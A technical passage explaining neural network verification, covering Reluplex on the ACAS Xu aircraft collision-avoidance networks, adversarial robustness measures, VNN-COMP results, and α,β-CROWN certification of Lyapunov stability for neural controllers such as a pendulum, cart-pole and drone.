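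They describe this as a weakness of norm-bounded attacks in general, but all the norm-bounded attacks in the Freeway comparison used the infinity norm. The fake ball in the 2017 attack changed the meaning of the scene within a 1-norm budget. Freeway's input is a single screen of 7,056 pixels, and at ε = 15/255 the scaling of Huang and colleagues would give a 1-norm attacker a budget of 415, enough to turn 415 pixels from black to white and draw a false car. On Freeway, frames from the history-conditioned diffusion model were closer to the true frames in the 2-norm than frames from PGD with small budgets. The experiments do show that a small infinity-norm box leaves out the most damaging realistic images. A large 1-norm ball would include many of them, along with a vast number of images that no camera would produce.

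The diffusion attack requires the true state at every step, the policy and its Q-values, and a separate diffusion model for each game. It also has no corresponding verification method, because a verifier needs an exact description of the set it must cover. Sun and colleagues define a realistic frame as one close to some frame that the game can produce, but they can't compute that distance, so they use the second network's reconstruction error instead. Two numbers per input are enough to describe a box exactly, but nobody has written down the set of realistic street scenes.

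## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks and exact verification

An aircraft collision-avoidance network takes a few physical quantities as input rather than thousands of pixels, so a box of input values can describe a range of encounters exactly, and a verifier can check all of them. The standard examples are prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for uncrewed aircraft.

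Engineers treat collision avoidance as a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes, compute the best decision for each situation by dynamic programming, and store the answers in a table (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that 45 small networks can replace the table and need less than 3 megabytes.

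The system bases its advice on seven quantities. Two of them, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, select one of the 45 networks. That network takes the other five as inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers.

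The networks are convenient for testing verifiers because they are small enough for exact methods, have a serious purpose, and can be downloaded by anyone. They also come with requirements that a pilot would understand, such as never reporting "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a bad advisory between the tested points.

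### How exact verification works

A ReLU is active when it passes a positive number through and inactive when it outputs zero. If we fix which ReLUs are active, the whole network becomes a single linear function. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with a different linear function for each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs that some input produces. An exact verifier uses this as follows:

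1. It introduces a variable for each input, and two for each ReLU: z for the number that goes in and h for the number that comes out. The weighted sums between layers become linear equations.
2. It adds the box, which takes two linear inequalities per input.
3. It adds the opposite of the property. If the property is "u is positive", it adds u ≤ 0. If the property is "the advisory stays the same", it adds "one of the other four advisories scores at least as low".
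4. It asks a solver whether any values satisfy all of this together with h = max(0, z) for every ReLU. If such values exist, the input among them is a counterexample. If none exist, the property holds everywhere in the box.

The solver may be a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logical reasoning about alternatives with arithmetic, or a mixed-integer solver, which optimises a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers.

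### A network with two ReLUs

Take a controller with two inputs and two ReLUs:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = max(0, z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = max(0, z₂)

u = 0.5 − h₁ − h₂

At the reading (0, 0), u is 0.5. We want to know whether u stays positive when each input can be off by up to ε = 0.2. The solver searches this box for a point with u ≤ 0, which means h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.5. There are four cases.

| Active ReLUs | h₁ + h₂ | Largest value in the box | Can it reach 0.5? |
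|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ | 0.4 | No |
| First only | x₁ + x₂ | 0.4 | No |
| Second only | x₁ − x₂ | 0.4 | No |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No |

All four cases fail, so u is positive throughout the box. With ε = 0.3 the first case succeeds, because the output at (0.3, 0) is −0.1. The critical value of ε is 0.25, where 2x₁ reaches 0.5.

Bounding the two ReLUs separately would be as loose as the bound calculated by hand for the one-input controller. With ε = 0.2, it would allow u to fall to −0.3. The exact method avoids this because it keeps the equations that tie z₁ and z₂ to the same inputs.

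A mixed-integer solver handles the cases with a switch b for each ReLU, which must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z + M(1 − b), h ≤ M·b

With b = 1 these inequalities force h = z, and with b = 0 they force h = 0. The constant M must be large enough not to exclude any real solution. The solver first lets b take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The box limits z, which allows a smaller M and therefore a tighter bound on u. With ε = 0.2, |z| is at most 0.4, so M can be 0.4, and the linear program gives a lower bound of −0.1 on u. With M = 1,000 the lower bound is only −999.7. Neither bound proves the property, so the solver has to try b = 0 and b = 1 separately, but the tighter bound leaves far less to search in a large network.

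### Why Reluplex could handle 300 ReLUs

Each additional ReLU doubles the number of cases, so 300 ReLUs give 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. We can expect such growth in the worst case because the verification problem is NP-complete, which Katz and colleagues proved by building logic out of ReLUs. For values q₁, q₂ and q₃ that are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network built from such expressions can encode any 3-SAT problem, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve every 3-SAT problem fast.

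Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, puts off the case distinctions. It extends the simplex method, which solves linear constraints by repeatedly adjusting variables that are out of bounds. Reluplex at first treats z and h as unrelated. When it finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, it looks for ReLUs where h differs from max(0, z) and adjusts either z or h. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five such repairs.

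It also keeps tightening the range of each z, because a ReLU whose z can't change sign doesn't have to be split into two cases. In the two-ReLU example, moving the reading from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) puts both z₁ and z₂ between 0.1 and 0.9 when ε = 0.2. Both ReLUs are then active throughout the box, so the problem is linear. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

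Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight easy queries, each of which had a solution. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The other solvers had four hours per query. Gurobi, a mixed-integer solver, solved three queries. Of the four SMT solvers, two solved two queries each and the others solved none.

### Norms that a linear solver accepts

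An infinity-norm limit needs nothing beyond the inequalities for the box. For the 1-norm, we can add a variable tᵢ for each entry vᵢ of the perturbation and require

tᵢ ≥ vᵢ, tᵢ ≥ −vᵢ, t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ ε

Each tᵢ is at least the absolute value of vᵢ, so the last inequality limits the 1-norm. Everything remains linear.

The quadratic 2-norm limit, v₁² + … + vₙ² ≤ ε², can't be rewritten this way because the boundary of the ball is curved. Some mixed-integer solvers accept quadratic constraints, but Reluplex doesn't. A user could enclose the ball in a flat-sided shape, and a proof for that shape would also cover the ball. But a counterexample might lie inside the shape and outside the ball, so the method would no longer be exact.

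In the two-ReLU example, all three norms give the same critical size, 0.25, because the smallest harmful perturbation changes only x₁. The choice of norm here affects only how much computation the solver needs.

### Properties and robustness of the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, most of them over boxes of inputs defined in physical units. One property requires that a network never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and both aircraft are flying fast towards each other. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours of computing. Another property requires that one particular network, after a "weak left" advisory and with large vertical separation, output either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". After eleven hours Reluplex found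 a counterexample, an input where the network's output differed from that of the table it was meant to replace.

A network's behaviour can be acceptable even when verification finds a counterexample. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory.

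The Reluplex paper also tested local robustness, meaning that the advisory stays the same for every input perturbation of size at most ε in the infinity norm. The tests used one network, five arbitrarily chosen inputs and five values of ε. In the table, "proved" means that no allowed perturbation changes the advisory, and "broken" means that Reluplex found one that changes it.

| Input | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 |
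|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proved, 57 s | proved, 609 s | broken, 24 s | broken, 239 s | broken, 135 s |
| 2 | proved, 5 s | proved, 57 s | proved, 285 s | proved, 1,167 s | proved, 5,880 s |
| 3 | proved, 1 s | proved, 53 s | proved, 99 s | proved, 436 s | proved, 863 s |
| 4 | proved, 7 s | proved, 656 s | broken, 1,168 s | broken, 977 s | broken, 2 s |
| 5 | proved, 6 s | proved, 221 s | proved, 1,331 s | proved, 4,344 s | proved, 14,560 s |

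The critical size lies between 0.025 and 0.05 for inputs 1 and 4, and above 0.1 for the other three. Proofs take longer as the box grows, because a larger box leaves more ReLUs undecided. For input 5, proof time rises from six seconds to four hours. The time to find a counterexample is more erratic. Much of that search time was avoidable, since any counterexample at 0.05 is also a counterexample at 0.075 and 0.1.

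Results for five inputs to one network are little evidence about the other 44 networks, or even about other inputs to the same network. The definition also works poorly near the boundary between two advisories. The advisory has to change somewhere, so an input close to the boundary has a tiny critical size even if the network is behaving correctly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore suggest limiting how much any score may change instead. With ε = 0.018 and five inputs, the hardest of these proofs took more than ten hours on one machine, or two and a half on five machines. Ideally the limit would hold for all pairs of nearby inputs in a region. Proving this requires two copies of the network in one query, which Reluplex could handle in 2017 only for networks with a few dozen ReLUs.

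### What ε means for an aircraft

The networks' inputs are measured in feet, radians and feet per second, so a single ε makes sense only after we rescale them. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists the rescaling constants for the versions of the networks used in verification competitions. We subtract an offset from each input and divide by a scale, which is roughly the width of the input's permitted range. To convert ε into an input's physical units, we multiply it by that input's scale.

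| Input | Scale | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 60,261 ft | 1,507 ft | 3,013 ft |
| Direction to intruder | 2π rad | 9° | 18° |
| Heading of intruder | 2π rad | 9° | 18° |
| Own speed | 1,100 ft/s | 27.5 ft/s | 55 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 1,200 ft/s | 30 ft/s | 60 ft/s |

If the perturbation sizes in the robustness experiment refer to rescaled inputs, the advisory at input 4 stays the same under simultaneous errors of up to 1,507 feet in distance, 9 degrees in each angle and about 30 feet per second in each speed, but can change if these limits are doubled. If they referred to raw units, ε = 0.1 would allow an error of 5.7 degrees in each angle but only about an inch in distance.

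An error of 1,507 feet is large for collision avoidance. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) defines a near mid-air collision, for a related system, as a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The scale reflects how widely each input can range, not how accurately a sensor measures it. The head-on property above uses a box of a very different shape, with a rescaled half-width of about 0.0025 for distance and 0.1 for the aircraft's own speed, a ratio of 40.

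Even after rescaling, the box can contain physically impossible points. With ε = 0.05, a box around an intruder 1,000 feet away includes distances down to −2,013 feet. A tester can cut off the negative distances and still have a box. Angles are harder to handle because π and −π are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the input range. An intruder almost directly behind the aircraft has an angle near one of these ends, so a box around it leaves out nearby directions at the other end unless the tester adds a second box.

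### How far gradient attacks overshoot

An exact verifier can also be used to evaluate an attack, by finding the true critical size and comparing it with the attack's result. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to find the true critical size for two small image classifiers.

Both networks classify handwritten digits of 784 pixels and have fewer than 100 hidden neurons. Carlini and colleagues trained one normally and the other on adversarial perturbations, following Mądry and colleagues. They took ten images and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine other digits, which gives 90 cases per network and norm. They first ran a gradient attack by Carlini and Wagner, which minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for missing the target digit. Starting from that result, they used Reluplex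 to search for smaller perturbations until they knew the smallest size to within 0.001. The averages below cover only the cases in which Reluplex finished.

| Training and norm | Cases finished | Size found by attack | True smallest size | Average improvement over attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, infinity norm | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Normal, 1-norm | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
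| Adversarial, infinity norm | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, 1-norm | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Excluding the second row, which has six cases, the attack came close on average, but in many individual cases the true smallest perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's. The attack had followed the gradient into a local minimum, and starting it from random nearby points didn't help much. It found the better solution only when Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the one Reluplex had already found.

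The cases that finished may also be the easier ones. For the normally trained network in the infinity norm, the attack's average perturbation was 0.042 in those cases but 0.063 over all 90, so Reluplex tended to finish where the perturbation was small. The result still helps explain why approximate verifiers, in the experiments that compared them with PGD, certified perturbations 1.5 to 5 times smaller than those at which PGD succeeded. If attacks on digit classifiers typically overshoot by about 12%, most of that gap comes from the verifier. This is only an indication, because the networks and attacks differed.

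The 1-norm runs finished less often, partly because of how Carlini and colleagues wrote the constraint. They expressed each absolute value as max(0, 2v) − v, which added 784 ReLUs to a network that had fewer than 100. The linear form with the extra variables tᵢ would have needed no extra ReLUs.

Adversarial training raised the average smallest adversarial perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, in the 35 infinity-norm cases that finished for both networks. Reluplex has ruled out smaller perturbations in those cases, so no future attack can lower these averages. In seven of the 35, however, the adversarially trained network was less robust, by 12.8% on average.

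### Current verifiers on the same networks

The ACAS Xu networks are still a benchmark in the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 186 queries about the 45 networks, with time limits that total six hours, or just under two minutes per query on average. A tool scores nothing for a query it can't answer in time. All thirteen tools entered this benchmark. In 2017 Reluplex needed about ten days of computing to answer 166 queries about the ten properties, and ran out of time on five more. A tool that answers all 186 competition queries in time therefore does comparable work at least forty times as fast, though on much stronger hardware that may include a graphics processor.

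In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) abolished the bonus for speed, so tools no longer gain points for being faster than the time limits require.

Part of the progress comes from splitting the input box. With only five inputs, halving the box once along each dimension gives 32 smaller boxes, and many ReLUs have a fixed state in each of them. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) adds a method for trimming off the parts of a box that a linear bound has already settled, which in some cases reduces the number of subproblems by 96%. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both years and works mainly by bound propagation.

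A verifier is a program and can be wrong. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors don't guarantee soundness. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with an AI coding agent, took second place in 2026. Another entrant, SobolBox, relies on a search by sampling and optimisation to report that properties hold, so its developer describes those answers as unsound.

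Rounding matters most close to the critical size. In the two-ReLU example, u is always positive for ε = 0.2499. If the judges allowed inputs to leave the box by 0.0002, they would accept (0.2501, 0) as a counterexample, and one tool could prove a property that another had apparently refuted. Since 2026 a counterexample has had to lie strictly within the stated limits. A tolerance of 0.0001 remains for the network's output, but a counterexample that depends on it can't count against another tool's proof.

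### One decision and a whole flight

Each of these proofs covers a single decision. In the head-on property, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. Reluplex proved that the networks will not output "clear of conflict" in this situation, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, it is too late for a turn to prevent a collision, and avoiding one depends on earlier advisories.

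Even if the property held at every earlier moment, that might not be enough to avoid a collision. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would never output "clear of conflict", but the aircraft would stay roughly on its old course. Proving local robustness may also be insufficient, because it shows only that the advisory doesn't change within the box, and that advisory may be wrong.

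In a MathWorks example, an intruder approaches from the left, and both aircraft hold their course until they collide after 100 seconds. As the distance shrinks, the network's advisory changes from a weak right turn to a strong right turn, and then to a strong left turn just before the collision. This is an open-loop test, because the aircraft does not follow the advisories and the example uses the same network throughout. In a real flight, the first turn would change all later distances and angles, and the system would switch to a different network after the "weak right" advisory.

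Researchers have therefore also studied the ACAS Xu networks in a loop with a model of the aircraft, as Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues do in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*. Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, alternate between verifying the network's decision and computing where the aircraft could be next. A separate competition, organised by Sasaki and colleagues, covers these closed-loop problems instead of VNN-COMP. One of its benchmarks is VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It issues a new advisory every second, so a 100-second encounter contains 100 decisions. The sensor error can differ at each one, and a wrong advisory changes both the aircraft's path and the network that makes the next decision.

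## Stabilising controllers checked with the α,β-CROWN verifier

A controller that balances a pendulum may run for years, so no verifier can check the whole run step by step. Control engineers instead use a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to each state and behaves like energy. V is zero at the resting state, and everywhere else it is positive and falls at every step. If V falls in one step from every other state in some region, and the system can't leave that region, then V keeps falling and the system comes to rest.

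Write g(x) for the state that follows x when the controller acts. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues state the condition as

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V falls by at least a tenth per step, so after ten steps it is at most 35% of its starting value.

A weak motor can't return a pendulum to its resting state from every angle and speed, so the condition usually holds only in some neighbourhood of that state. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system returns to rest, and a Lyapunov proof identifies part of it. For example, suppose a system has two state variables, V = x₁² + x₂², and each step multiplies the state by 0.5 + 0.4V. At V = 1 the factor is 0.9, so V falls to 0.81. At V = 1.25 the factor is 1 and the state doesn't change, while at larger V the state grows without bound. The region of attraction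 is therefore the disc where V is less than 1.25.

For a verifier, the condition is a single inequality, F(x) ≥ 0, where

F(x) = (1 − κ) V(x) − V(g(x))

F contains the controller, the physics and two copies of V, which is often also a neural network. α,β-CROWN accepts any function made of elementary operations such as sums, products, sines and ReLUs, so it can treat F as one large network. The box it searches is now a range of true states, which the controller receives without error. The size of the box depends on the angles and speeds the engineer wants to cover, not on sensor accuracy.

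α,β-CROWN proves only strict inequalities, but at the resting state V is zero both before and after the step, which leaves no margin. Users therefore allow a tiny tolerance or leave out a small neighbourhood of the resting state. If they leave out the neighbourhood, they prove that the system reaches it and stays there, but not that it comes exactly to rest.

### Bounding a network with straight lines

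Exact solvers handle a ReLU by considering its two cases separately. Bound propagation avoids the cases by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose the number z that enters a ReLU lies between l and r. If l is at least 0, the output is z, and if r is at most 0, the output is 0. Otherwise,

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ r(z − l)/(r − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower one passes through the origin.

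To find a lower bound on the output, α,β-CROWN works backwards from it:

1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs.
2. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the weight is positive, or its upper line if the weight is negative.
3. It substitutes the weighted sums that enter those ReLUs, which gives an expression in the ReLUs of the layer before.
4. It repeats this until only the network's inputs remain.

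The result is a linear function that never exceeds the output in the box. The formula that sets each input to one of its limits gives this function's minimum over the box. The pass takes about as much computing as one gradient. The limits l and r for each ReLU come from running the same procedure on that ReLU's input instead of the output.

The two-ReLU controller from the aircraft section shows what this gains over plain intervals:

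u = 0.5 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

If both inputs range from −0.2 to 0.2, each ReLU receives a number between −0.4 and 0.4. Interval arithmetic bounds the two ReLUs separately, which gives the loose lower bound of −0.3 from before.

With l = −0.4 and r = 0.4, the upper line is 0.5z + 0.2. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

u ≥ 0.5 − 0.5(x₁ + x₂) − 0.2 − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2 = 0.1 − x₁

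The two x₂ terms cancel because the linear method accounts for both ReLUs depending on the same input. The linear bound's minimum over the box is −0.1, which doesn't prove that u is positive either but is closer to the true minimum of 0.1. Intervals prove that u is positive for any ε below 0.125, and a single linear pass does so for any ε below 0.167, while the true threshold is 0.25.

The slope α of the lower line does not affect the bound in this example, because both ReLUs have negative weights. In general it does, and any value between 0 and 1 is sound, so the verifier can adjust the slopes by gradient steps to make the bound as high as possible. The α in the tool's name refers to these slopes, and CROWN is the underlying bound propagation method.

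α,β-CROWN encloses other operations between lines in a similar way. For a sine it uses tangents and chords, and for a product of two variables it uses four planes that depend on the variables' limits. This is how it can include the physics of a pendulum, which a solver for piecewise linear functions cannot do exactly.

### Splitting the box

The lines fit a ReLU more tightly when z has a smaller range, and they fit exactly once z can't change sign. So if a pass is inconclusive, the verifier uses branch and bound. It cuts the box in two, bounds each half, sets aside every box where the lower bound is positive, and keeps cutting the rest.

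It matters which input the verifier splits. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer a rule that uses the linear bound just computed: multiply the size of each input's coefficient by the width of the box in that direction, and cut where the product is largest. In the example, the bound 0.1 − x₁ gives x₁ a score of 0.4 and x₂ a score of 0, although both sides are equally long. The lower bounds on u show that this is the right choice:

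| Box | Lower bound on u |
|---|---|
| Whole box | −0.1 |
| Cut x₂: either half | −0.033 |
| Cut x₁: x₁ from −0.2 to 0 | 0.233 |
| Cut x₁: x₁ from 0 to 0.2 | −0.033 |
| Cut x₁ again: x₁ from 0 to 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Cut x₁ again: x₁ from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.02 |

Cutting x₁ twice proves the property, after five bounding passes in all. Cutting x₂ first would have left both halves open.

The verifier needs finer boxes as ε approaches the critical size. It has to halve x₁ twice at ε = 0.2, five times at 0.24 and eight times at 0.249. The number of inputs is a more serious problem, because halving every side once gives 32 boxes for the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, but 4,096 for a network with twelve. Graphics processors help because the bounding passes for different boxes are independent, so α,β-CROWN can run tens of thousands at once.

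The tool can also split on a ReLU, treating "z is positive" and "z is negative" as separate subproblems. The β in the name refers to the multipliers that account for these conditions in the bound. Splitting on ReLUs suits image networks with thousands of inputs. Control problems have few inputs, so Li and colleagues mostly split the input box.

### Attack first, then proof

α,β-CROWN contains a gradient attack as well as a verifier, and normally runs them in this order:

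1. PGD searches the box for a counterexample from a large batch of starting points. If it finds one, the property is false and the run ends.
2. A single bounding pass over the whole box attempts a proof.
3. Branch and bound cuts up the box, with further attacks on the smaller boxes, until it has a proof, a counterexample or no time left.

Verification of the two-ReLU controller can end at any of the three stages, depending on ε. With ε = 0.3, PGD quickly finds a point where u = −0.1, although it cannot move from a quarter of the starting points because both ReLUs are off there and the gradient is zero. With ε = 0.1, PGD finds nothing and the first bounding pass proves that u is at least 0.2. With ε = 0.2, PGD again finds nothing and the first pass is inconclusive, so the verifier has to use branch and bound.

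Running the attack first saves time, because an attack takes seconds and branch and bound may take days. If the attack finds no counterexample, branch and bound then determines whether one exists. If time runs out before it finishes, the tool reports "unknown".

### Regions that are not boxes

α,β-CROWN searches boxes, but Lyapunov functions lead to other shapes. The natural region to certify is a level set, which contains all states where V is below some number ρ. A system that starts there and never increases V can't leave. A box has no such property. In the made-up system above, consider the box where both variables lie between −1 and 1. At the corner (1, 1), V is 2 and the factor is 1.3, so V rises to 3.38 and the state leaves the box. The decrease condition is therefore false for this box, even though the system returns to rest from most of it.

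The remedy is to keep the box as the search domain but require the decrease only inside the level set. The verifier has to prove that for every x in the box,

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in the box

States outside the level set pass automatically because they satisfy the first alternative. g(x) must stay in the box because the level set may extend beyond it, where V is unchecked. In the example with ρ = 1, the condition holds for κ = 0.1 because V falls by at least 19% everywhere in the disc.

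During branch and bound, a small box passes as soon as the verifier can prove one of the two alternatives throughout it. Boxes that straddle the edge of the level set are difficult because the first alternative fails in part of them. They can still pass if V also decreases a little way beyond the edge, as it does in the example, because ρ = 1 is well below 1.25.

Without the implication, we would have to shrink the box until V falls everywhere in it, then take the largest level set that fits inside. In the example, the half-width would shrink to 0.79, because the corners would otherwise lie outside the region of attraction. The largest disc inside that box has half the area of the region of attraction. With n state variables, the corners of a box are √n times as far from its centre as its faces are, so the volume of a round region would shrink by a factor of n^(n/2), which is 216 for six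 variables and about 3 million for twelve. Li and colleagues warn that this workaround is likely to fail even when V is a valid Lyapunov function.

The same method treats a disturbance as an additional input with its own bounds. Any condition on the disturbance that isn't a box constraint is added to the list of alternatives.

In continuous time there is no next state, so the condition is on V's rate of change, which is the gradient of V multiplied by the system's velocity. The verifier has to bound the gradient of a neural network as well as its output. It also has to show that the motion never points outwards where the level set meets a face of the box.

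### From two state variables to twelve

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) added bounds for such gradients to α,β-CROWN and compared it with dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions that earlier studies had relied on. On six problems with two state variables, α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds per problem, while dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours.

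For a cart-pole, a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, with six variables, α,β-CROWN took 58 hours to check only the states where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. A proof for this thin shell shows that the drone can't leave the region inside it, since it would have to cross the shell, but doesn't show that the drone comes to rest. The main obstacle is multiplying the gradient by the velocity, because linear bounds fit products poorly.

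The controllers and Lyapunov functions came from two-stage training. The first stage produces a rough Lyapunov function V and a controller that works in simulation. The second stage uses PGD to find states where V does not decrease, and trains on them. With the first stage alone, the simulated runs of the cart-pole and the drone converged in all five repetitions, but no repetition passed the PGD test. After both stages, PGD found no violations, and α,β-CROWN could certify the cart-pole.

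A violation here is a state from which V doesn't fall. The system may still return to rest from that state, since the fault may lie with V rather than the controller. For a drone with twelve state variables, more than a million simulated runs all converged, yet longer PGD searches often still found violations. These refuted the proposed proof of stability but didn't show that any flight failed.

Training on counterexamples improves V only at the points that PGD finds. The tutorial describes an alternative, certified training, which uses the verifier's lower bound as the training objective. This is possible because the bound is differentiable with respect to the network's parameters. For the six-variable drone, certified training gave a model that α,β-CROWN verified five times as fast as one trained on counterexamples.

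### Reusing the bounds that fail

When a bounding pass doesn't prove the property for a whole box, it often proves it for part of the box. In the two-ReLU example, the first pass gave u ≥ 0.1 − x₁, which is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.1. Ordinary branch and bound discards this partial result, splits the box and bounds both halves from scratch. Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses the result to cut the box down to the unproved strip, where x₁ is between 0.1 and 0.2. The next pass gives a lower bound of 0.02 on that strip, so the proof takes two passes instead of five.

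Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping because it shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all the open states. In complete clipping, the verifier also uses the leftover inequality directly when it bounds individual ReLUs. Each bound requires solving a small linear program, which the method does by sorting a list of numbers. A standard solver limited to ten iterations took about 880 times as long for similar accuracy.

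The paper and the conference slides by Zhou and colleagues report these times for control problems, with a limit of three days for the last three:

| Problem | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 Lyapunov queries from VNN-COMP | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
| Cart-pole | 1,602 s | 484 s | 142 s |
| Drone, six variables | timeout | 58 hours | 22 hours |
| Drone, larger region | timeout | timeout | 29 hours |

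The 96% reduction in subproblems comes from the first row, where their number fell from 142 million to 5 million. The time fell by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem takes longer. On nn4sys, a benchmark outside control, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Complete clipping helped much more on the harder control problems, where it made the cart-pole proof eleven times as fast and let two of the drone proofs finish within the limit.

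The last three rows all concern thin shells. V again ranges from 0.2 to 0.20001 for the cart-pole and the first drone, and from 2.0 to 2.1 for the larger region. The cart-pole's 1,602 seconds and the earlier 21 hours are therefore times for different problems, so their ratio isn't a speed-up. The boxes around these shells are large, however. The first drone's extends at least 12 units from the centre in every coordinate, and almost 89 in one.

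### A pendulum with an unreliable motor

None of these proofs allows for disturbances. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) trains controllers to balance a simulated pendulum while disturbances act on its motor. The pendulum weighs 150 grams and is half a metre long, and its motor is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. The controller is a small recurrent network with two memory variables, so the closed loop has four state variables.

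In the first experiment, a disturbance d adds up to 0.075 newton metres to the torque at each step, or takes up to that much away. This is a tenth of the motor's limit. V can't be expected to fall at every step under such a disturbance, so Junnarkar and colleagues prove a weaker condition called dissipativity. It lets V rise, but only by an amount that depends on the disturbance:

V(next state) − V(x) ≤ γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖²

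where e consists of the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and γ is 100. If we add this up over a run that starts at rest, the sum of the squared outputs is at most 10,000 times the sum of the squared disturbances. This limits energy, like the H∞ norm. The second part of the certificate limits peaks: if the system starts in the level set and no single disturbance exceeds its limit, the system stays in the level set forever.

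The second part seems more useful here. If the disturbance stays at its limit the whole time, the energy bound allows a root-mean-square output of 7.5, in a mixture of radians and radians per second, which is too large to ensure that the pendulum stays near the top. The energy bound becomes informative only for much smaller disturbances.

The theory bounds each disturbance in the Euclidean norm. Since α,β-CROWN needs a box, Junnarkar and colleagues search the infinity-norm box around the Euclidean ball and add the ball as a condition, as with a level set. For the pendulum, the box and the ball are identical because the disturbance is a single number. For a robot with several motors, the certificate would cover the ball but not the corners of the box.

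In the second experiment, the motor's torque can differ from the commanded value by up to 25%. The error may vary from moment to moment, and V must not increase under any such error. Because the limits of the error depend on the command, the researchers write the error as 0.25 times the command times a new variable between −1 and 1, which gives the verifier a fixed interval to search.

Training alternates between using PGD to find states and disturbances that violate the conditions and adjusting the controller and V to remove the violations. Another term in the loss rewards a larger level set. When PGD has found no violations for several rounds, the researchers simulate runs from outside the current box and enlarge it to include those that converge. After training, they fix both networks and search for the largest level set that α,β-CROWN can certify, first rejecting candidates in which PGD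 finds a violation.

Junnarkar and colleagues derived the baseline method for comparison. It replaces the motor's torque limit and the sine in the pendulum's equation with quadratic inequalities, which leads to a linear matrix inequality (LMI). The table gives the certified areas in the plane of angle and angular velocity, in radians times radians per second, with the ratio to the baseline in brackets.

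| Method | Disturbed torque | Uncertain motor |
|---|---|---|
| LMI, initial controller and V | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| α,β-CROWN, initial controller and V | 8.2 (51.2) | 6.0 (7.6) |
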